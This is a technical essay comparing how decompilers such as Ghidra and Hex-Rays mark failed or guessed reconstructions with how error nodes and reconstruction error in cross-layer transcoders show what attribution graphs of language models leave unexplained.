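# Failure markers in decompiler output and error nodes in attribution graphs

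## What do a decompiler and a replacement model reconstruct, and what do they leave over?

A decompiler translates machine code, the instructions a processor executes, back into source code that a person can read. Security analysts use decompilers on malware and other software whose source they do not have. An attribution graph does a comparable job for a language model. It describes how the model got from one prompt to one output, as a network of linear effects between units that researchers hope to interpret.

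Decompilers and replacement models both produce incomplete reconstructions. A decompiler often prints a failure marker, which is any sign in its output that it could not recover a piece of the program or only guessed at it. An attribution graph contains error nodes, which represent whatever the replacement model's interpretable units miss. The part a reconstruction leaves unexplained, its residue, arises differently in the two cases because the methods work differently.

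### What compilation discards

Suppose a program has a short loop that adds up the amounts in a list of orders. In the source code, the programmer has named the list and the field, declared that an amount is an integer, and written the loop with the keyword `for`. A compiler might turn this into instructions that load four bytes from an address, add them to a register, advance the address by sixteen, compare it with an end address, and jump back if it is not there yet. The compiled code no longer contains the word "amount" or any statement that sixteen bytes make up one order.

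*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) covers 405 studies and describes how compilation generally changes a program. Compiled programs often lack variable and function names, comments and much of the type information. Conditionals and loops become branches, and data structures may survive only as memory accesses and offset calculations. Optimization further obscures the original structure, for instance by copying the body of one function into another or unrolling a loop into repeated code. Because many different source programs can compile to the same machine code, a decompiler cannot in general recover the original. At best it produces a source program that behaves the same way and has a sensible structure.

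### How a decompiler works

The first decompilers were built in the 1960s to move programs from one kind of computer to another. Cristina Cifuentes's 1994 doctoral thesis supplied the framework that Shimane and colleagues still build on: a processor-specific front end, a processor-independent analysis core, and a back end specific to the output language. The commercial Hex-Rays decompiler made C-like text the standard output after 2007. Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released as open source in 2019, is a good example because its internals are publicly documented. Ghidra's *Decompiler Analysis Engine* lists fifteen steps between a function's starting address and the printed C.

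Ghidra starts by decoding the bytes at the function's starting address as an instruction. It then works out where execution can go next and adds those addresses to a list, repeating the process until it has covered the function. Even this step depends on assumptions, such as whether a called function returns. Some functions, such as `exit`, never return to the code that called them, so a compiler can place data directly after the call. Ghidra's *Improving Disassembly and Decompilation*, a set of training slides, warns that if the tool does not know that a function never returns, it will try to decode that data as instructions. Ghidra recognizes standard non-returning functions by name and looks for evidence of others, with a threshold that the user can adjust.

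The decompiler next lifts each instruction, translating it into an intermediate language that is the same for every processor. Ghidra's is called p-code. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark paper, explains that an intermediate language makes registers, memory and side effects explicit. The decompiler groups the lifted operations into basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches, and connects them in a control-flow graph that shows which blocks can follow which. It also rewrites the code so that each variable is assigned in exactly one place, which makes it easy to trace where a value came from.

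Most of the simplification happens in a loop over this representation. Ghidra removes operations whose results are never used. It also spreads type information. For example, a value in a floating-point instruction is presumably a floating-point number, and so is a copy of it. Ghidra also applies a long list of rewrite rules, each of which replaces one pattern in the code with a simpler equivalent. Compilers often turn a division by a constant into a faster multiplication, for instance, and Ghidra has rules to turn it back. Ghidra then tries to express the control-flow graph as loops, if/else blocks and switch statements. Jumps that fit none of these forms stay in the output as jumps to a label.

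Finally, Ghidra merges its many low-level variables into fewer, more natural ones, adds type casts to make the C legal, chooses names and prints the text. Its documentation describes part of the merging as speculative. The documentation of angr, an open-source binary analysis tool, lists much the same passes, from control-flow recovery and lifting, through variables and types, to structuring and code generation.

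Much of the decompiled code is inferred, even where it looks clean. One exercise in the training slides uses a record with four fields and a function that uses only the first and third. When Ghidra automatically reconstructs the record from that function, it includes only those two fields. The other two appear only after the analyst runs the reconstruction on a second function that uses them. Ghidra also infers function signatures, the number and types of a function's inputs and outputs, when it has no saved signature it can rely on. It does this with local heuristics, so two calls to the same function can appear with different signatures a few lines apart.

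### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long vector of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the path they take, the residual stream, as a shared channel from which every component reads and to which it adds its own output. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state of the stream before layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

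$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part moves information between token positions, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. The matrices are the model's parameters and stay the same for every input, while the values the model computes along the way, its activations, change with the text.

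Such a network is hard to read neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to spread each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

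Neurons may also be easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the coherence of the texts that activate a given unit. Neurons scored about as well as the learned units meant to replace them when the test used the texts that activated each unit most strongly, but worse when it used texts from the whole range of activations.

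### Features, transcoders and what they miss

Those learned units, called features, are each active on few inputs and ideally stand for one recognizable property, such as "this text is about Copenhagen". The simplest tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of $z$.

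An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model without describing how an MLP turns its input into its output. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

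Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs in their present form, define the CLT as follows. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the true output of the MLP there. The encoder computes the feature activations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell),$$

where JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers contribute:

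$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the true and the rebuilt MLP outputs, summed over the $L$ layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2.$$

The sparsity loss charges for every active feature:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

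Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is the decoder vector containing everything that feature $i$ writes to any layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so the sum roughly counts the active features. The formula includes the length of the decoder vector because the network could otherwise lower the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoder.

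The two losses conflict because more active features improve the reconstruction but make the explanation longer. $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff. Some reconstruction error is therefore expected, since a CLT with none would probably need so many active features that nobody could read the result.

Researchers usually measure the residue as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the true activations. For layer $\ell$,

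$$\mathrm{FVU}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^\ell - \hat y^\ell\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^\ell - \bar y^\ell\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar y^\ell$ is the average MLP output and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. Papers commonly report a single figure, the mean over all layers.

That error is substantial. Ameisen and colleagues reached a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% on a small 18-layer model, using 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features and 235 active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a fixed budget of 360 active features per token,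 which could be distributed across the layers in any way, and got an FVU of 27.07%. Their comparison CLT, which used JumpReLU and a sparsity penalty, had an FVU of 32.17% despite having more active features.

Larger dictionaries lower the FVU, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of features reduces FVU by about 11% of its value, so one doubling would take it from 27% to roughly 24%. If that trend held far beyond the range they tested, halving the FVU would require a dictionary about 76 times as large.

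FVU is also an imperfect guide to what matters for the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP with its most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. This replacement disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though its FVU was considerably worse. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the output.

A more direct test is to run the model on its features alone. The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output swapped for the CLT's reconstruction, while attention works as before. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test fairly hard by leaving out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the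 original half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining any particular output. For single prompts, they add back what the CLT's reconstruction misses, and error nodes represent this added part.

### Where the comparison comes from

Chris Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) compares reading a network to reverse engineering a program. Olah matches the program's binary with the network's parameters, the processor with the architecture, the program's memory with the activations, and a variable with a neuron or a direction in activation space. The essay cites earlier work by Voss and colleagues for the idea that parameters are like binary instructions and activations are like variables or memory.

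A reader cannot understand a statement like `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` represent. A reverse engineer must therefore divide a program's memory into variables and then work out what each one represents. Olah argues that interpretability has to do the same with activations. On this view, using SAEs and transcoders on a network is analogous to recovering variables from a compiled program.

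The two reconstructions are produced differently, however. A decompiler applies rules written by people to a discrete program. Each rule either matches a piece of code or doesn't, and where none matches, the low-level operation usually stays in the output at an identifiable spot. A rule can also match where it shouldn't. For example, a decompiler may wrongly merge two variables and print ordinary-looking C. This is an unmarked error, a wrong or missing piece that carries no warning. A transcoder is a statistical fit to continuous activations. Its reconstruction is almost never exact, so subtracting it from the true activation leaves a vector, the error term, at practically every layer and token position. The error term varies in size.

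Newer decompilers blur this distinction. Of the 394 primary studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 117 use machine learning, mostly to recover names, refine the output of an existing decompiler or translate machine code directly into source. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) report in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* that traditional tools leave visible placeholders where their analysis falls short, whereas decompilers built on language models tend to fill those places with invented fields, types and function calls. Fitting a method to data evidently does not make its failures visible. Researchers can compute a CLT's error term because they can compare the reconstruction with the true activations, number by number, but an analyst with only a binary has no original source to compare with. Does either method's output show where the reconstruction failed, precisely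 enough for a reader to know which parts to distrust?

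## How does a decompiler show where it gave up?

A decompiler's failure marker can be an error message in place of a whole function or a single odd type name within a printed function. Different markers mean different things. Some mean that the output still contains the program's behaviour, but not as ordinary C. Others mean that the behaviour is unknown, usually because the decompiler couldn't determine where execution goes next. Still others appear in complete, readable C that depends on a guess, for example about the type of a value.

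### Refusing a whole function

The Hex-Rays decompiler runs inside IDA, the same company's disassembler. When the decompiler cannot finish decompiling a function, it shows a message instead of C code. Hex-Rays' *Troubleshooting* lists 31 such messages. Some concern trivial matters such as a missing licence, while others identify a problem in the code, often with the address where the analysis stopped.

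| Message | Trigger |
|---|---|
| `cannot convert to microcode` | The decompiler could not translate an instruction into microcode, its intermediate language |
| `invalid basic block` | A block of code jumps out of the function, runs into something that is not an instruction, or contains garbage |
| `positive sp value has been found` | The stack pointer is higher than it was at the start of the function |
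| `switch analysis failed` | The decompiler could not interpret an indirect jump, one whose destination the program computes as it runs, as a switch statement |
| `call analysis failed` | The decompiler could not work out how a call passes its arguments |
| `stack frame is too big` | The function's local data takes up more than 1 MB |

The address shows where the analysis failed, but the mistake may be elsewhere. This can happen with the stack pointer, which holds the address of the top of the stack, the memory area where functions keep their local data. The stack usually grows toward lower addresses, so a function lowers the pointer to make room and raises it again before it returns. If the pointer ends up above its starting value, the function has apparently removed more data than it added. The code may really do this, or IDA may have the wrong figure for how much data an earlier call removed.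 If IDA's figure is wrong, the message can point to a normal instruction further down.

Hex-Rays describes `call analysis failed` as the most painful message, and its cause is also hard to trace. In the documentation's example, a program pushes three values onto the stack and then calls two functions in a row. According to the types IDA has for them, one function takes three arguments and the other takes one, so the calls need four values. At least one of the types is presumably wrong, but the message does not identify which one.

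A refusal leaves the reader with no information about the function, but it doesn't mislead them. Hex-Rays has replaced some refusals with weaker signals. If two variables seem to overlap in storage, the decompiler normally prints the function with those variables in red, and refuses only if the user has turned on the `HO_IGNORE_OVERLAPS` option. If it cannot analyse a function's opening instructions, which set up the stack, it tries to include them in the output. The documentation describes `exception analysis failed` as obsolete because the decompiler now ignores exception handlers. The user gets C code for more functions, but some of it lacks the handlers and doesn't mark where they are missing.

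Ghidra can also fail on a whole function. Its change history (Ghidra, 2026) lists several fixes for such failures. Version 11.4 (June 2025) fixed a bug that stopped Ghidra from decompiling some functions with a particular floating-point operation. Version 12.1 (May 2026) fixed an endless loop in the analysis of certain switch statements.

### Instructions with no C equivalent

Most processor instructions do something that C can express, such as adding two numbers. Instructions that control the processor itself often do not. Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #71* shows what happens to them, using a function from the firmware of a PowerPC device. The function stores values in four special-purpose registers, for which C has no notation. Hex-Rays therefore leaves the instructions as inline assembly, which is assembly language embedded in C:

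```c
_R29 = (unsigned __int16)word_3FFFD4;
__asm { mtsprg0   r29 }
```

The first line loads a 16-bit value from memory, and the second copies it to the special register SPRG0. Hex-Rays detected that the second instruction reads register `r29`, so it created the pseudo-variable `_R29` to show where the value comes from. No information is missing, because a reader can look up `mtsprg0` in the processor manual to find out exactly what the second line does. An analyst can also set Hex-Rays to print the instruction as a function call, which looks tidier.

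When Ghidra cannot model an instruction exactly, it represents it as a black-box operation with inputs and outputs, which appears in the decompiled code as a function call. In one exercise from Ghidra's training slides, a program prints "Hello World!" by using the instruction `SYSCALL` to ask the operating system to write the text. The decompiled code contains `syscall()`, which looks like an ordinary call but has no function behind it to inspect.

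In that exercise, the black box also makes the decompiled code around it less accurate. Ghidra assumes that `syscall()` has no side effects. Before `main` returns, the program puts values in the registers `RDX` and `RAX`, which on this processor can together hold one large return value. Ghidra therefore gives `main` the return type `undefined [16]`, meaning sixteen bytes of unknown type. Even when the decompiler preserves an instruction, the reader should check what it assumed about the instruction's effects on nearby code.

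### Control flow that the decompiler could not follow

If Ghidra cannot follow a path through a function any further, it ends the path with an artificial halt, a made-up return instruction labeled with the reason. Ghidra's *FlowInfo Class Reference* lists four reasons: a bad instruction, an unimplemented instruction, missing or truncated code, and a preceding call that never returns. In the C output, the halt for a bad instruction appears as `halt_baddata()`. Ghidra also adds comments that begin with `WARNING`. The wording below comes from Ghidra's source code.

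| Comment | Trigger | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| `Bad instruction - Truncating control flow here` | The bytes do not form a valid instruction, or Ghidra cannot access them | The path ends |
| `Unimplemented instruction - Truncating control flow here` | Ghidra has no definition of what the instruction does | The path ends |
| `Too many instructions -- Truncating flow here` | The function exceeds a size limit | The path ends |
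| `Function flow out of bounds: ... flows to ...` | Execution leaves the address range that Ghidra allows for the function | The path ends at the boundary |
| `Treating indirect jump as call` | Ghidra could not find the destinations of an indirect jump | A call and a return replace the jump |
| `Subroutine does not return` | Ghidra believes that the called function never returns | The path ends after the call |

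This output doesn't show what the program does after such a halt. For an out-of-bounds jump, it does show the destination, so the reader can look at the code there. Hex-Rays has a similar marker, `JUMPOUT(...)`, for a jump to an address outside the function. An unresolved indirect jump is worse because the reader has no destination to look up. Binary Ninja, another commercial decompiler, tags such jumps.

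A bad-instruction warning often has a harmless explanation. The training slides include a program with two disassembly errors in different places, both caused by Ghidra not recognizing that the function `loopForever` never returns. Ghidra therefore tries to decode whatever follows the calls to it. Once the analyst corrects that function, both errors go away. Malware authors also trigger these warnings on purpose by putting junk bytes in a branch that never runs. The branch depends on a condition that always has the same result but is too complicated for a decompiler to work out, so Ghidra warns about the junk bytes anyway.

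Some warnings accompany correct output. In another exercise, a two-byte jump instruction jumps to its own second byte, so the processor uses that byte in two different instructions. Ghidra's disassembly listing shows an error because it normally assigns each byte to only one instruction. The decompiler follows the actual path and produces correct C code, but still prints a warning.

User settings affect which of these signals appear. By default, Ghidra cuts off the path at an unimplemented instruction. It also has options to abandon the function with an error or to skip the instruction as if it did nothing. If it skips the instruction, the only trace is a general warning above the function, `Control flow ignored unimplemented instructions`, which doesn't show where the skipped instruction was.

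Even the more specific comments are not always in exactly the right place. According to Ghidra's *Program Annotations Affecting the Decompiler*, a comment normally goes directly above the line of C that contains the instruction it refers to. If the decompiler has simplified that instruction away, the comment moves to the closest associated line, usually in the same basic block.

IDA keeps a separate list of problems from disassembly, the stage before decompilation. Hex-Rays' *The following problems may occur* includes `INDIRJMP` for indirect execution flow, `BADSTACK` for a stack pointer that IDA could not trace, and `DECISION` for bytes that IDA itself classified as instructions or data. A reader who looks only at the C code can easily miss this list.

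### What disappears when a jump table is lost

Compilers often turn a switch statement into a jump table, a list of addresses the program can jump to. The invented function below takes a number called `kind` in register `edi` and an amount in `esi`, and handles the amount differently for each kind.

```
00401000  cmp  edi, 3
00401003  ja   0040101e                  ; above 3: default
00401005  mov  eax, edi
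00401007  jmp  qword ptr [rax*8+402000h] ; pick an address from the table

0040100e  lea  eax, [rsi+5]              ; case 0
00401011  ret
00401012  lea  eax, [rsi+rsi]            ; case 1
00401015  ret
00401016  mov  eax, esi                  ; case 2
00401018  neg  eax
0040101a  ret
0040101b  xor  eax, eax                  ; case 3
0040101d  ret
0040101e  mov  eax, -1                   ; default
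00401023  ret

table at 00402000:  0040100e  00401012  00401016  0040101b
```

The first two instructions check that `kind` is no greater than 3. The jump at `00401007` then multiplies `kind` by eight, the size of a table entry in bytes, and goes to the address stored at that position. A correct decompilation looks like this:

```c
int adjust(uint kind, int amount)
{
  switch(kind) {
  case 0:  return amount + 5;
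  case 1:  return amount * 2;
  case 2:  return -amount;
  case 3:  return 0;
  default: return -1;
  }
}
```

To recover the switch, the decompiler must work out how many entries the table has, because nothing in memory marks its end. Ghidra first follows all the ordinary jumps in the function and saves the indirect ones for later. For each indirect jump, according to its source code, it copies the partly reconstructed function, simplifies the copy, and works out where the jump can go. In the example, it would use the check against 3 to limit the table to four entries. According to the documentation of its jump-table code, Ghidra then checks the addresses it found. If this check removes some of them, Ghidra prints a warning. Otherwise it follows the code at each address, works out the case labels, and hides the arithmetic and the bounds check so that the result looks like a switch.

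IDA relies more on recognizing typical instruction sequences. Hex-Rays' *jumptable.hpp*, part of the 2026 development kit for IDA, provides a class that can match a sequence even if the compiler has reordered its instructions or mixed others in among them.

The example is simple, and Ghidra should have no trouble with it. Real code is often less convenient. The training slides mention one common problem, which is that Ghidra cannot determine the bounds of the switch variable. It then warns that there are too many branches. If this happened here, the output would look roughly as follows:

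```c
int adjust(uint kind)
{
  int iVar1;

  if (3 < kind) {
    return -1;
  }
  /* WARNING: Could not recover jumptable at 0x00401007. Too many branches */
  /* WARNING: Treating indirect jump as call */
  iVar1 = (*(code *)(&PTR_00402000)[kind])();
  return iVar1;
}
```

The two comments apply to the line below them, which corresponds to one seven-byte instruction. All four numbered cases are missing, sixteen bytes of code in total. The default case remains because an ordinary jump leads to it. Readers can't tell from the comments how many cases are missing or what they do, and the replacement line is misleading because the original program calls no function there. The parameter `amount` is also missing. Only the missing cases use it, so without a saved function signature, Ghidra is unlikely to infer a second parameter.

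In a longer function, the output could be wrong well past the marker. Suppose each case stored a result in a variable, with the default case storing -1, and then continued to shared code that reported an error if the result was -1. With the table lost, the default case would be the only path to the shared code. Ghidra could then infer that the result is always -1 and remove the test. The reader would see a function that always reports an error when it reaches the shared code, with the warning several lines above and nothing suspicious about the error report.

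Hex-Rays can respond to the same problem by refusing to decompile the whole function. Its troubleshooting page mentions unrecognized table jumps as a possible cause of `invalid basic block`, and the Hex-Rays FAQ warns that functions with unrecognized switches in old databases will fail to decompile. The reader then loses even the default case, which was recoverable. But the refusal cannot give the reader a false picture of the function, whereas Ghidra's marker can, because it covers only part of the damage.

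Treating an indirect jump as a call is sometimes reasonable. If Ghidra finds only one possible destination, the code is treated as probably a thunk, a small piece of code that just passes control to another function. According to the source code, Ghidra still prints the comment `Treating indirect jump as call` in this case, but without a warning above it about a failed recovery.

A decompiler can also find the wrong number of cases. *Ghidra cheat sheet*, a set of personal notes, describes jumps through a table with no range check before them. Ghidra may then assume that every value of the index register is valid and treat whatever follows the table as more addresses. In unoptimized code, a decompiler can instead find too few cases. A comment in angr's source code describes a program that sets the switch variable to 1 shortly before the bounds check, although other code can also reach the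 check. An analysis that assumed the variable was always 1 would miss the other destinations, so angr replaces the 1 with an unknown value.

A marker may also depend on the version of the tool, because switch recovery keeps changing. Ghidra 11.4.2, from August 2025, improved its handling of switches whose bounds check the compiler has copied into several blocks. An analyst who opens an old project in a newer version may therefore find some warnings gone, even though the binary is the same.

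### Guesses about types and variables

After recovering control flow, the decompiler has to infer the program's data types from little information. Ghidra uses types such as `undefined4` when it can determine only a value's size, in this case four bytes. The value could be an integer, a floating-point number or part of something larger, and a reader should not assume any of these.

Ghidra has other notation for code that handles bytes in a way that doesn't fit the variables it has identified. The documentation on annotations gives this example, in which `text` is an array of characters:

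```c
text._8_2_ = 0x7677;
```

The first number is an offset and the second is a length, so the program writes two bytes starting at position 8. An x86 processor stores the lowest byte first, so this puts the letter `w` at position 8 and `v` at position 9. Perhaps the compiler combined two separate assignments into one. Ghidra also uses helper operations for such cases. `CONCAT` joins two values end to end, `SUB` extracts some bytes from a value, and `ZEXT` pads a value with zeros to make it longer.

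These expressions are opaque casts, and so are the type conversions that Ghidra adds when it cannot determine the real type. For example, if a program reads from a position in a record where Ghidra has no field name, Ghidra may print a cast to a pointer to a value of the right size. The guess is about how the bytes divide into variables and what types those variables have. The operation on the bytes is usually correct, so a reader can normally trust that an assignment to `text._8_2_` writes two bytes at position 8, but should not conclude that the programmer treated them as a unit.

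Recent Ghidra versions print fewer of these markers, partly because the reconstruction has improved and partly because users can now hide some of them. Version 11.4 can simplify more cases in which the compiler has packed several variables into one register, and version 12.1 can show bitfields, which are record fields smaller than a byte or not aligned to one. Version 12.1 also adds a command in the decompiler window that turns the display of casts on and off. Hiding casts makes the code easier to read but doesn't improve Ghidra's type information.

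Variable names can be markers too. In Ghidra, a name that starts with `in_` or `unaff_` typically means that the function reads a register that it has not yet written to and that does not hold one of its parameters. A name that starts with `extraout_` can appear when the program seems to use a register value that an earlier call should have destroyed. The cause is often a wrong function signature. For example, if `in_RAX` appears, the training slides recommend looking for a called function that Ghidra wrongly treats as returning nothing, since return values normally go in `RAX`.

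But these names also appear in correct reconstructions. One exercise compares two functions that check whether two blocks of memory are equal. The first accepts blocks of any length. The second always compares eight bytes, so its loop runs at least once and sets the processor's flags, which record the result of a comparison. The compiler therefore leaves out an instruction that would set the flags before the loop. Ghidra does not detect that the loop must run, so it includes the case where the function returns a result based on the old flags, and prints `in_ZF` and `in_CF`. The binary contains no error, and Ghidra has not misread any instruction.

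Hex-Rays uses colour for similar purposes. Red marks variables that overlap in storage because the decompiler could not find a consistent way to divide registers and stack locations among them. A line that changes a red variable may therefore change another variable too. Orange marks a value that may be undefined. In the PowerPC example, Hex-Rays marked a variable in orange because it came from the register that holds the function's return address. The caller sets that register, so the function contains no assignment to it.

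Ghidra also guesses which code can run. If it concludes that a block is unreachable, it removes the block and prints `Removing unreachable block`, with the address, at the top of the function. In one exercise, a program sets the global variable `status` to zero and then tests it. Ghidra assumes that the variable is still zero and deletes the code for the other outcome. But something outside the function, such as a hardware device, might change `status` before the test. When the analyst declares that the variable can change at any time, Ghidra restores the missing code. Until then, the body of the function looks complete, and any comments attached to the deleted block are hidden.

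Jumps that fit no loop, if/else block or switch also leave markers, because they appear in the C code as `goto` statements. *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, a paper on this step of decompilation, treats these statements as signs of a failure to recover the program's structure. Like inline assembly, a `goto` preserves the program's behaviour. Its label shows where execution continues, so the reader can follow the program with some effort. The marker is somewhat ambiguous, because C programmers sometimes write `goto` themselves.

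## Which decompilation errors carry no marker?

If a decompiled function contains no warnings, an analyst can infer that the decompiler met no problem it is built to report, but the code may still be wrong. Hex-Rays' troubleshooting page divides failures into five categories: crashes, failed internal checks, refusals to decompile a function, incorrect output, and unclear output. Users notice the first three at once because they get no C code, but incorrect output can look just like correct output.

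A decompiler prints no marker when one of its rules matches where it shouldn't and the result is consistent with the rest of the function. In *FuzzFlesh*, Gorzynski and Donaldson (2025) consider such errors more serious than crashes. They cite interviews in which malware engineers said they preferred decompiled code but switched to the harder-to-read disassembly when they suspected a mistake. If an error is unmarked, the engineers have no reason to switch.

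### Live code removed as dead

A decompiler has to delete many of the operations it generates. *A Formal Semantics for P-Code* (Naus, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2022) shows the first five instructions of a small function, which Ghidra translates into 23 p-code operations. Thirteen of these are for a single comparison, because that instruction also sets several processor flags. After simplification, two operations remain. A warning for each deletion would make the output unreadable. Ghidra prints a warning when it removes a whole block as unreachable, but not when it removes individual operations whose results seem unused.

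Such a removal is harmless only if the results really are unused. Chambers (2022), in *earlyremoval, in the Conservatory, with the Wrench*, an article on the website of the security company Fox-IT, traced a case in which they were not. Chambers was writing a script to find text in programs written in the language Go. Go stores much of its text in one long block with no sign of where one piece ends and the next begins, so the script had to find the places where a program puts the address and length of a text on the stack. The test program only printed one line. In simplified form, the relevant machine code was:

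```
lea  rax, [4c584ah]      ; address of the text
mov  [rsp+10h], rax      ; put the address on the stack
mov  [rsp+18h], 15h      ; put the length, 21, on the stack
...
call fmt.Fprintf         ; print it
```

When Chambers listed the p-code that Ghidra 10.1.2 had produced for this function, the call was there, but all thirteen instructions leading up to it were missing. A debugging version of the decompiler, which records every change to chosen instructions, showed how this happened:

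1. Ghidra translated each `mov` into p-code that calculates an address, copies a value and writes it to memory.
2. It replaced the register `rax` with the constant it held, so the first write now stored the address of the text directly.
3. It recognized that both writes went to the stack and turned them into assignments to stack variables.
4. It attached these variables to the call as possible arguments, along with other candidates, ten in all.
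5. It then removed all ten candidates, which left a call without arguments.
6. Nothing used the stack variables any more, so Ghidra deleted the assignments as dead code.

The deletions in the last step follow from the step before, because if `fmt.Fprintf` took no arguments, the program would have no use for the stored values. Chambers suspected that the underlying problem was a wrong function signature or calling convention (the rules for where a program puts the arguments of a call). As a test, Chambers delayed dead-code removal for stack variables, and the missing assignments reappeared.

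Chambers reports no warning about any of this. The first hint came from an optional Ghidra analysis that works out function parameters and is off by default for a program like this one. After Chambers ran it, the call went from no arguments to thirteen, which was also wrong. The machine code puts seven values on the stack for this call, and Ghidra had added six more from registers. A reader might have become suspicious anyway, since a printing function needs something to print, but when the function is unfamiliar, a call without arguments looks normal.

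Ghidra has changed since 2022 and may now handle this program correctly, but the same kind of error can occur wherever an early guess makes later code look useless.

Conditions and branches can also disappear. As the previous section described, Ghidra warns when it cannot recover a jump table. But Gorzynski and Donaldson found a program whose jump table had five entries, while Ghidra's decompiled `switch` had only four cases and lacked the one for the value 0. A mistake in how Ghidra reconstructed loops caused the omission, and its developers have since fixed it. The partial `switch` was more misleading than a complete failure because it looked finished.

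*D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error in angr. The original function compares each entry in a list with a search term and returns the one that matches. The version angr produces keeps the comparison but omits the `if` that depends on its result, so the function seems to return the first entry, whatever the search term is.

Exception handlers are a special case because Hex-Rays omits them deliberately, according to its troubleshooting page. These handlers run when something goes wrong, so a function that catches a malformed file and carries on would look as if it did not handle malformed files. The page attributes this behaviour to "the current version" without giving a number, so analysts should check what their own release does.

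People who write scripts often work directly with Ghidra's p-code, which can also contain errors. Naus and colleagues found that Ghidra 10.1.4 often gave conditional branches the wrong destination in the simplified p-code, although the correct destinations were available elsewhere in Ghidra's interface. Ghidra's developers agreed that the p-code was semantically incorrect but did not consider this a bug, because they thought preserving the original jump's destination was more important. Naus and colleagues found at least one tool built on this p-code that was susceptible to the error.

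### Dropped and invented arguments

Machine code doesn't list a function's parameters or record whether it returns anything. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the original function fills in four fields of a record and returns nothing. The decompiled version fills in the same fields but then returns the record's address. That address may well be in the return register when the function ends, but the programmer never meant it as a result.

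One remedy is to assume that a function returns nothing if no other function uses its result. Dramko and colleagues tested this rule on source code from a large collection of GitHub projects and found that it was right for 76.1% of functions, averaged over projects. Ghidra appears to follow the rule, and Hex-Rays appears not to. In their sample of 25 functions, Hex-Rays added a nonexistent return value 11 times and never dropped a real one, while Ghidra added none and dropped one. Both policies therefore produce wrong signatures, and a declared return value looks the same whether it is known or guessed.

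Debug information, a record of names and types that the compiler leaves in some programs for developers, does not always make decompiler output more accurate. Zou and colleagues found that Ghidra could misread it in several ways. If the compiler had recorded one function twice, with the parameters in different orders, Ghidra could print them in the wrong order. If several functions shared a name, Ghidra could fail to match one of them to its record and print it without any parameters. In one example, a function that decodes text in image files loses all three of its parameters and becomes `decode_text_chunk(void)`. In C, `void` here means that the function takes no arguments, so the output gives a false signature where a marker would have been appropriate.

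### Wrong constants, signs and widths

Some errors change only one number or symbol. Zou and colleagues report these examples from Ghidra:

| Original | Ghidra's output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `x < 128` | `x < -128` | The condition is never true for a signed one-byte value |
| `1LL << (code & 0x3f)` | `1 << (code & 0x3f)` | The number shrinks from 64 bits to 32, so larger shifts are undefined |
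| `code < 0xff` | `code < -1` | The condition is never true, since `code` is an unsigned byte |
| `-0x18` | `&DAT_ffffe8` | A small negative number looks like the address of some data |

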